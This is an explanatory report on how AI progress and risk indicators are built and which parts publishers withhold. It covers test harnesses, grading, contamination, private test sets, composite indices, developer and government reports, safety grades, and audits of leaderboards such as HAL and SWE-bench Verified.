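# Open and Proprietary Methods for Tracking AI Progress and Risk

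## What an AI progress indicator is made of, and which parts can be withheld

An AI progress indicator is a number, grade or chart published to show how capable or risky AI systems are, and how that changes over time. Some indicators are composite indices, which are single scores that an organisation makes by weighting and adding the results of several tests. Others are test results that developers publish alongside their own models, reports from government institutes, and letter grades that outside groups give companies for safety. Governments, buyers and the public rely on all of them, mostly because they have no practical way to test a model themselves.

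Many publishers now keep part of their method secret. One withholds the questions, another the weights, and another a passage about pathogens, so a general argument for or against secrecy fits these cases badly. Publishers also have no settled custom to appeal to. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge".

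### How answers become a number

A test begins with tasks, also called items, such as answering an exam question, fixing a bug or analysing a long contract. Each task needs a way to recognise success. A maths question has an answer key, a coding task usually has a set of automatic checks that the finished program must pass, and a business memo has a rubric, a list of criteria that the memo must meet.

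The test harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which a model takes a test. For a quiz, the harness does little more than format the question, but *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that the choice and order of worked examples in the prompt can still change the result. The harness matters far more for agents, which are models that work through a long job in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It controls what the agent sees at each step, runs its commands, catches errors and ends the run.

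The choice of harness can change a score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own coding product. Six leading models in the standard harness scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. This is one model on one test, and the paper limits its claim to long tasks and models of similar strength. Within those limits, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

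The next part is grading. A program can compare an answer with the key or run the checks. For open-ended answers, testers often use another language model as the judge. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to compare such judges with human graders on a representative sample of answers.

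Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often run each task several times and combine the results. A model that solves a task once in three tries earns a third of a point if the tester averages the attempts, a full point if one success is enough, and nothing if the majority decides. All three rules are in use. The first measures typical performance, the second what the model can do at its best, and the third something closer to reliability.

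The last calculation combines several test results into one score. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One coding test has a weight of 10% and 66 tasks, each attempted three times, so one extra success in its 198 attempts adds about 0.05 points to the 100-point index.

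Some tests don't produce a percentage. In the knowledge-work test that carries the most weight in the index, judges mostly compare two models' submissions, and a formula turns wins and losses into a chess-style rating. To add this to the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 therefore becomes 0.5, which adds 7.5 points at the test's 15% weight. If the company had divided by 1,500 instead, the same rating would add 10 points. Neither divisor is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know which was used can't tell how much of a gap between two models comes from the models rather than the scaling.

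Whoever then draws the chart chooses which models to show, at which settings, and whether to include the margin of error. NAAIMES calls for the margin of error and a record of each model's "reasoning effort" (a setting for how long the model works before it answers).

### Content and design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) distinguishes test content from test design. Test content is the questions or tasks, the answers, the grading rule and the formula that turns answers into a score. Test design is what the test is meant to measure, how its makers built it, and the evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean.

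The SAT, the American college admission exam, is an example of a test with private content and a public design. Its publisher keeps the live questions secret but releases the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

Publishing a test's questions does not by itself show that the test measures what it is supposed to. bAbI, an old public set of reasoning puzzles, includes a part that is supposed to test basic deduction. For example, if sheep are afraid of mice and Jessica is a sheep, what is Jessica afraid of? *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a statistical analysis of many models' answers to 1,000 of these puzzles. The analysis sorted the puzzles into three clusters that matched the correct answer almost exactly, with "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Part of the difference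 between models was therefore which animal they tended to name. Finding this problem required the models' individual answers as well as the public questions.

Openness is therefore a matter of degree on two dimensions, content and design. Truong and colleagues classify Stanford's HELM, which publishes its questions and its reasoning, as open on both. They classify the SEAL leaderboards, run by the data company Scale AI, as closed on both, though they also say that SEAL explains a fair amount of its method.

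Each dimension has parts that can be released separately. A publisher can release questions without answers, or publish the formula and keep the questions secret. The harness doesn't fit neatly into either dimension and can be public or secret independently of the rest. The models' full responses and their scores on individual questions can also be released or withheld separately, but testers usually discard them or keep them private once they have the average. The parts are not fully independent, because a model's response often repeats the question, so releasing the response gives away much of the question.

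### Five terms

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so that scores overstate ability. In 2023 a researcher reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming-contest problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by difficulty when all the problems came from the easiest category. Contamination can happen without cheating, because questions on the web end up in training data by default, and a tester who uses a developer's online service has to send the developer every question.

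Gaming is a broader problem than leaked questions. It means raising a score without raising the ability the score is supposed to measure. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the strongest result. No questions had leaked, but if 27 equally good versions each get a slightly noisy score, the highest score will be about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone.

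A private test set is a set of questions or answers that developers and the public are not allowed to see. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, planned to start in summer 2026, volunteers will submit their models, and NIST will score them on unseen data and post the results on a public website.

A result is reproducible if an outsider can run the same procedure and get the same result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test. OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the earlier o1, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran both models in a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Nothing had been hidden, since OpenAI had stated its format and the makers published their recommended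 one only afterwards. But if OpenAI had left the format out of its report, an outsider who ran the same questions on the same model in the harder format would have got a different score without knowing why.

Hazardous detail is information in a test or its results that would help someone cause serious harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A test of whether a model knows these things has to contain some of them. For this reason, access to the full set of 107 tests in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) is restricted, and the public can see one pair of examples.

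### Three reasons that get run together

Publishers say they withhold parts of an indicator to prevent gaming, protect a business or prevent harm. These reasons overlap in practice. A set of expert-written virology questions, for example, may be dangerous to publish, easy to train on and expensive to replace. The reasons still need to be considered separately because they justify withholding different parts and stop applying at different times.

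Preventing gaming is a reason to hide questions, answers, and any responses that would reveal them. It is sometimes also a reason to hide the formula. Truong and colleagues cite work in economics on people whose pay depends on several measures. If they know the weights, they may concentrate on whichever measure is easiest to raise, while uncertainty about the weights can lead them to spread their effort. That result depends on assumptions about who knows what and who dislikes risk. Preventing gaming gives little reason to hide a test's design, because a developer who learns that a test measures chemistry and makes the model better at chemistry has done what the test is for. Once a test is retired, its questions can be published.

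Owners may also withhold parts of an indicator for business reasons, to protect what they sell. Vals AI, which tests models on the work of lawyers, bankers and doctors, says in *About Vals* that it scores on private sets to stop developers from training on them. It also licenses a larger private set to companies for their own checks, alongside a small open sample. Its two reasons for keeping questions private conflict, because preventing gaming favours giving nobody access, while licensing gives access to paying customers. Developers have business secrets too, including the model itself and the techniques that get the best out of it. None of this is a reason to hide who pays for a test or what the test is meant to measure.

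Preventing harm is the narrowest reason for withholding parts of a test, because it covers only dangerous material, which is rarely the whole test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of the risks of one model, the biology tests fall into three groups: public ones, private ones on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private ones that map directly onto harmful agents. The number of questions, the answer format, the grading method and the scores of human experts would normally not help an attacker. Reed and colleagues point out that developers can often publish even a sample question with the dangerous words removed. They treat contamination as a separate concern, and say that publishing one example does little damage in that respect. Yet they found no example question in any of the three developers' reports they examined. Preventing harm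 is also the reason that can apply longest. It has no natural end date, because a recipe stays dangerous after the test is retired.

The table gives a rough view of what each reason could justify.

| Part | Preventing gaming | Protecting a business | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Yes, until the test retires | Yes, if access is for sale | Only the dangerous ones |
| Grading rule and weights | Sometimes | If they are the product | Rarely |
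| Harness | Rarely | If it is proprietary | Methods of defeating a model's safeguards |
| Models' responses | Yes, where they reveal questions | Yes, where they reveal questions | Yes, where a correct answer is dangerous |
| Design | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Rarely |
| Final score | No | No | Disputed |

### Where the positions divide

People who accept all of these distinctions can still disagree about how much to publish. The disagreement is about whether secrecy keeps scores valid, whether publication helps people do harm, and whether review by a trusted checker can replace publication.

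Not all the evidence on honesty agrees with the GPT-4 example. The public and private parts of the test in *GIM* (2026) ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out as doing suspiciously well on the public questions. This is only one test, and the comparison was possible only because part of the test had been kept private.

Harm is harder to count, because damage may never be traced back to the published detail that contributed to it. Publishing the result itself can also cause harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with little training in biology could match or beat experts on some tasks with a model's help. The paper acknowledges that this finding might draw the wrong kind of attention, but defends publishing it on the ground that concealment would leave people designing safeguards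 without early evidence.

Much current practice already relies on an outside checker. When Reed and colleagues graded the developers' reports, they accepted a missing sensitive detail if an outside party had vouched for it. Testers who send private questions to a developer's servers rely on promises that the developer will not store them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that even a sincere promise does not rule out an accidental leak into later training. It proposes a sealed computing environment in which the evaluator never sees the model and the developer never sees the questions. That would protect both sides' secrets but would not show whether the questions were any good. A human checker can tell people that only with enough access to judge the questions and the freedom to publish a disagreement.

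## What four kinds of indicator publish and keep back

The companies, governments and nonprofits that track AI differ widely in how much they release, and so in how much an outside checker has to add. The publisher that keeps the most questions private is also one of the most open about everything else.

### A commercial index

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its nine-part Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026.

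| Test | Weight | What the model does | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15 | Business projects that run over several simulated weeks | Private, with a small public sample |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15 | Changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | Private |
| AA-Omniscience | 15 | Factual recall, with a penalty for wrong guesses | Private, with a public sample |
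| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15 | Scientific research jobs at a command line | Public |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10 | Research-level physics problems | Private selection, with answers held on a grading server |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10 | Software and system jobs at a command line | Public |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 | Expert-written exam questions | Public |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5 | Office workflows across simulated business apps | Private |
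| GDP.pdf | 5 | Questions about long professional documents | Public |

Private or held-out material carried about 20% of the index's weight until early September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share to 40% to make the index harder to game. Version 5 raised it to 60%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) advertised that version as the first built mostly on private data.

Nearly everything else is open. Artificial Analysis publishes the full prompts for AA-Briefcase, the limit of 500 steps per task, the software packages the model can use and the code of its own harness. It also names the models that act as judges and gives their reasoning effort settings. The AA-Briefcase judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose own models are on the leaderboard. Using a panel of three is meant to dilute any favouritism, although only one of them decides each check. Because the company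 names the judges, sceptics can at least look for bias on the public sample.

The published settings also show where scores can't be compared. Surge AI, the data company that made GDP.pdf, sends models the original PDF files and grades the answers with a Google model, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text with page images and grades with an OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis therefore warns readers not to compare its scores directly with Surge's.

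The company says less about why it chose its weights. In June 2026 it raised the share for agents from 25% to 34%, explaining briefly that it wanted to "further emphasize agentic tasks". By October the category had a new name and was back at 25%. Both choices are defensible, but while a buyer can see exactly what changed, they get little help deciding which weighting suits them.

### What an outsider can recompute

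Claude Opus 5.5, from the AI company Anthropic, led version 5 at launch with 58 points. An outsider with enough money could rerun the four public tests. Opus scored 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, worth 8.85 points, and 68% on HLE-Diamond, worth 6.8. No model scored above 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or 33% on GDP.pdf, so Opus earned at most 6.7 and 1.65 points on those. The four public tests therefore account for at most 24 of its 58 points.

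Someone who had confirmed all 24 points and knew nothing else could say only that the total was between 24 and 84. The other 34 or more points come from tests that only Artificial Analysis and the tests' owners can fully score.

First place is no easier to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 57, one point behind Opus. The launch announcement gives both models' results on two public tests, where Opus earned 15.65 points and Astra 15.85, a tie within rounding error. Opus's lead must therefore come from the other seven tests, five of which are private.

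Some of the 60 private points are easier to check than others. Artificial Analysis adjusted the public sample of AA-Omniscience so that models score about the same on it as on the hidden questions. An outsider could use the sample to estimate another 15 points, but would have to trust that the company matched the two sets well. For CritPt, approved researchers can submit answers to the grading server, but the list of 40 problems that count is private. Artificial Analysis started with 70 problems and dropped 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves all 30 of those and 61% of the other 40 gets 78% on the full set but 61% on the subset.

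That leaves 35 points, on AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AutomationBench, that outsiders mostly have to take on trust. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, sells an AI coding agent, and Zapier, which made AutomationBench, sells software that automates office work. Trusting the index therefore partly means trusting companies other than its publisher, which have their own products to sell. This doesn't show that either test is slanted, and companies in the business have good reason to know what useful work looks like.

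The company's indices for particular professions, which reuse many of the same tests with different weights, depend even more on private tests. Artificial Analysis publishes every weight, and the private share is 75% for the Legal Index, 80% for Finance & Accounting, 90% for Healthcare & Medical and 95% for Strategy & Ops, where an outsider can recompute only 5 points out of 100.

The secrecy also makes these scores harder to interpret. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four business scenarios. It is used to represent running legal matters in the Legal Index, hospital and pharmacy workflows in the Healthcare & Medical Index, and engineering deliverables in the Engineering Index. A lawyer who wants to know how much law is in those tasks can look only at the sample. Keeping the other tasks private also hides part of the test's design, because the evidence that it measures legal work is in the tasks.

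### When the scale moves

A second problem with composite indexes has little to do with secrecy. Once every leading model scores near the top of a test, the test no longer separates them, so the publisher replaces it with a harder one and all the scores fall.

This happened in January 2026, when version 4 replaced version 3. Artificial Analysis dropped three older tests of general knowledge, coding and competition maths and added harder ones. No model had got worse, but VentureBeat reported that top models now scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the old version.

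It happened again in the autumn. On 2 September Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, a score of 59. Eight weeks later the world's best model scored 58. A chart joining the two scores would suggest that AI had become slightly less capable.

The company published nine numbered versions of the index during 2026, counting small corrections. It keeps a dated log of what changed in each, so readers can see where the series breaks. But to make scores comparable across versions, someone has to run the old models on the new tests, which is expensive and sometimes impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard of AI trends, used the index for its chart of progress since 2023 but dropped it in November 2026 because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

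Artificial Analysis launched a companion, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. It describes the Progress Index as one scale that "stays consistent over time", so that readers can compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same method for its Capabilities Index and explains it in its *Methodology*. The model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D, are on the same scale. In the standard form, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

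Suppose a is 1 throughout. An old model scores 50% on test Y, so its capability equals Y's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on Y, so its capability is 2 units higher. The newer model then scores 50% on a harder test, Z, so Z is 2 units harder than Y. The old model never took Z, but the formula predicts that it would score about 12%. Test Y links the two models, and a chain of such links can span years.

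The links are also the weak point. If the newer model had seen Y's questions in training, its 88% is too high and the gap between the two models is too large. Anyone judging a continuous index therefore needs to know which tests connect the old models to the new ones, but the brief descriptions of the Progress Index don't list them. Artificial Analysis gives the method, the general source of the data (its own evaluations) and the rule that each model appears at its highest-scoring setting. That rule matters because Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the main index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. The chart therefore shows what the best models can do regardless of cost.

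Outsiders can fill some of the gap, because Artificial Analysis publishes each model's score on each test. The blogger datamager, annoyed by the resets, used those scores to build a continuous scale modelled on the SAT, and found a rise of nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years. Building the scale required the per-test scores but not the private questions.

Epoch discloses more about what goes into its own index, but the data are less uniform in quality. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* groups the tests by the source of their scores, and some of the older ones, such as the maths test GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU, rely on results that developers reported. Epoch also adjusts scores for guessing. On a four-option quiz, where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because it is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The index's whole scale shifts slightly whenever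 Epoch adds data, and its zero point is arbitrary, so only the gaps between models are meaningful.

### Developers' own measures

Developers have information about their models that no outside tester can see. They publish some of it in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. The measures most relevant to risk are often the hardest to check.

Anthropic tracks general capability with its own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, made the two easy to confuse, and the next day Anthropic changed the wording to distinguish its "internal fork" from Epoch's public leaderboard. The fork uses Epoch's public formula, but its input includes Anthropic's scores for its own models, some of them unreleased, so a reader can't look the results up on Epoch's site.

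Anthropic uses the slope of this index to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judged the risk from automated AI research to be low. It said that the model was well below Anthropic's human researchers and that the speed-up was in line with current trends. That conclusion relies on a trend line, which depends heavily on which models are included.

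METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, worked inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of its findings, METR fitted a line to the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models. The scores had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. METR saw two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind the leaders in 2025 and catching up, in which case 1.4 is more accurate. Or other companies' earlier models may have been more closely tuned to these tests, in which case 1.4 is too low.

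To choose between those explanations, a reader would need the evidence METR used, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR said the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

Anthropic discloses more about a second measure, which estimates how much of its research Claude does. It divided the work of building models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each one every month on Epoch's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and no task was fully automated.

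Claude is rating its own importance, which is an obvious concern. Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff and reported that they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore about as reliable as a person's, but people's ratings are not very reliable, so a shift of a few points between months may mean little. Anthropic gives figures only for the share that Claude led, so Globaia had to measure the other levels from the chart.

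The evaluator's own published summaries have limits too. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a staff member, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) published observations on Mythos 5.2 dated 23 September, nearly seven weeks after making them. Both agreements were unpaid. METR wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR explains all this at the top of each summary, which is far better than not disclosing it, but readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

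OpenAI has used a more concrete measure. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a private test built from 20 real problems that had each held up a major project at the company for at least a day. The model gets the old code and records and has to explain what went wrong. The test is easy to understand and hard to fake, since the answers were never on the public web. Outsiders cannot reproduce it, because the questions consist of OpenAI's internal code. With only 20 problems, each additional success adds 5 percentage points to the score.

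Google, by contrast, relied partly on an outside test in its safety reporting on the Gemini 3 models. It used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR designed and also gave to human experts. Outsiders can read how METR built the test and how the experts did, but they depend on Google for the models' score, which it reports as one average across the tasks.

### Government reports

Governments can test models before release and build tests from classified knowledge. Their results should therefore contain information nobody else has, but much of it is missing from what they publish.

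The UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. It presents most results as trends by release date and does not name the models behind them. This presumably makes it easier for developers to hand over models early, and it keeps the institute out of arguments about which company is ahead. But readers can't check its results against other sources. If the institute found that a model completed half of a set of tasks, and its developer had reported 70% on a similar set, nobody outside would notice the conflict.

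The anonymity also hides changes in the sample. A rising trend among unnamed models could reflect better models or a change in which developers were included from year to year.

By contrast, in September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by name with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, the latter built with universities and other agencies. Readers can rerun the public part, as with a commercial index. But the choice of subject was hardly neutral, since a US agency was evaluating a company from its country's main rival. The centre also tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and the public mostly learns about those tests from the companies' own system cards.

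Two trackers outside government name every model they cover. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which scores models on what they could do in areas such as cyberattacks and on how safely they behave, then combines the two into a Risk Index. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, keeps capability and safety on separate leaderboards in its AI Dashboard.

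When a risk score combines capability with refusal, a capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can score about the same as a weak model that refuses nothing, yet the two call for different responses. The capable model becomes dangerous once somebody gets past its refusals. Publishing both components next to the combined score solves most of this problem and gives away nothing that an attacker could use. Neither organisation has to persuade developers to hand over unreleased models, which is probably why they can name developers publicly. It also means that they usually can't report on a model until after its release.

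### Grades for safety

A grade for safety practices has no secret questions, since the companies know what the graders would like to see. A publisher can, however, keep back the reasoning behind the grade.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, while OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The scores follow the American school scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about one step, such as from C+ to B−.

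The indicators and the evidence for them are public. How the experts turned that evidence into grades is much less so, because the institute let each expert decide how much each indicator should count. This is a reasonable way to use experts, and a fixed formula might well do worse, but it means readers can't calculate the 2.66 from the 37 indicators. Small gaps between scores also deserve caution. If one reviewer on a panel of eight marked a company a full letter lower, its average would fall by 0.125, nearly half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

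*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, shows that graders can publish their reasoning in full. The paper uses 65 criteria to score the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are the documents where companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. It gives reasons for each of the 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Because the frameworks are also public, a company that thinks its score on criterion 40 is unfair can point to a sentence the graders overlooked, and readers can decide who is right.

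The framework study can be this open partly because its question is narrow. A framework is a published document, and scoring it means reading it closely. The AI Safety Index also assesses what companies do, where the evidence is patchier and reviewers have to infer more. A company could score well on the framework study by writing a good document and then ignoring it, so someone choosing a supplier would want both the framework score and the Index score.

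The table sets out what each kind of publisher releases.

| Part | Commercial index (Artificial Analysis) | Developers' measures (mainly Anthropic) | Government reports (UK and US) | Safety grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions or criteria | Public for 40 of 100 points | Kinds of task described, internal material private | Topics described, many tasks private | Public |
| Grading and formula | Public for the main index, in outline for the Progress Index | Epoch's formula is public, Anthropic's inputs only partly | Described in general terms | Averaging is public, but experts choose their own emphasis in the AI Safety Index |
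| Harness | Public, with prompts and settings | Partly described | Partly described | Does not apply |
| Evidence behind the result | Scores on every test | Selected figures, with much of METR's evidence redacted | Mostly combined into trends in the UK, test by test for DeepSeek in the US | Evidence is public, and the framework study also gives reasons for all 780 scores |
| Names attached to results | Yes | Yes, except for some unreleased models | Mostly no in the UK, yes for DeepSeek in the US | Yes |

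## The case for publishing everything

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, prompts and harness, but outsiders can still confirm less than half of its leading model's score. In most of science, a measurement is accepted because others can repeat it. People who want everything published therefore consider a score that only its publisher can compute to be an assertion, however honest the publisher is.

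Advocates of publishing everything also worry about who gets to decide how models are judged. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig et al., 2025) accepts that private tests reduce contamination, but objects that they "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, scoring and changes to the questions. People who disagree about a public question can read it and argue over it, but if the question is private, the curator's judgment stands. This matters even when the curator has no commercial interest, because a sensible but hidden choice can still decide which model ranks first.

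Advocates of publishing everything can point to gaps in the public record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied about a sixth of these settings and the developers supplied none. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Some of those differences must be ordinary noise, which the threshold does not account for, but without the settings nobody can tell which.

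Developers' comparisons with their rivals have the same weakness. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, found that 22 copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, and only eight reran the rival models under one setup.

### What outsiders can do with HELM

Stanford's HELM is the usual example of full publication. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task and released every prompt, every answer and the code. Before that, developers chose their own tests, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. HELM raised this to 96% and gave every model the same style of prompt, because the prompt's details alone could move one model's score from 30% to 80% on the same task. HELM also lists what it does not cover.

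Outsiders can rerun any part of Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The full 2022 exercise took 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees to commercial developers and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, but the example command in the project's online documentation runs only ten philosophy questions on one small model. Someone with no computing budget can read the individual prompts and answers in a web browser and judge whether an answer marked wrong really was wrong.

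They can also use the data for purposes its makers never planned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM and found that when both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. This matters to anyone who plans to have one model check another's work, and average scores don't show it. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) uses HELM's question-by-question results to calculate how many leaked questions would undermine the claim that one model beats another. A buyer looking at a private index can't do either calculation.

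### When the grader is at fault

The case for releasing models' answers as well as the questions is strongest for agents, because so much software stands between an agent and its score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025), built at Princeton University, covers 21,730 agent runs and publishes the logs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited HAL from those logs without running any models.

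One of HAL's tests has an agent change flight bookings for simulated airline customers. On the tasks that involved the booking database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the test, because of how the test was graded rather than because it was a generalist. The grading program ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general agent tended to send a closing message and stop without formally ending the conversation. The program therefore graded 51% of its conversations, against 98% of the specialist's, and HAL stored the rest as failures. Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the test's own rule to the ungraded conversations. The general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied.

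Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when calculating cost, and that its logs listed some of the grader's actions as the agent's. The maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and posted warnings.

Nothing about the original score looked odd, so on a private leaderboard the 13-point gap would probably still be there. Even with open code, the errors took time to surface. HAL's paper came out in October 2025, and Liu reported them the following September. Anyone who simply reran the released code would have reproduced the mistakes. Liu concludes that an audit requires openness, but someone still has to do the audit. HAL has left the faulty numbers in its archive, with notes beside them.

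### Settings that change the score

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, a model has to work out the rules of small puzzle games by playing them without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

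The two harnesses differ mostly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post about an earlier version, explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize reports both because it thinks the standard harness shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

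The choice can also change which model wins. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, compared with 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI then ran its model with its own settings and claimed a win.

The choice of harness also changes how fast progress appears to be. ARC Prize's results table shows OpenAI rising 92 points in eight weeks, from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in early September. But the July score came from the official harness and the September score from the adapted one. On the official harness, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large gain but 37 points smaller.

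Readers can work this out because ARC Prize publishes the code of both harnesses and replays of individual runs. It keeps the games it uses for scoring private, so the episode is a good argument for publishing settings but not for publishing questions.

Benchmark scores can also depend on how the grader is set up. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) kept the models' answers fixed on Arena-Hard, which an AI judge marks, and varied only how the judge worked. Asking the judge for only a verdict lowered the total by about 4 points. Rerunning the judge with no changes altered the outcome on 21% of the prompts, but moved the total by only about a point.

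### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. The model passes if its fix satisfies automatic checks, mostly written by the people who fixed the original bug. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard coding score in announcements of new models.

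By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

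At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious faults in the checks or the description:

- In 35.5%, the checks were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task asks for a feature in a code-analysis tool, and the checks then look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A model that writes a perfectly good function under another name fails.
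- In 18.8%, the checks were too wide and covered work that the task never mentioned. One description covers a single bug in a maths library, but the original fix had dealt with three, and the checks test all of them.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

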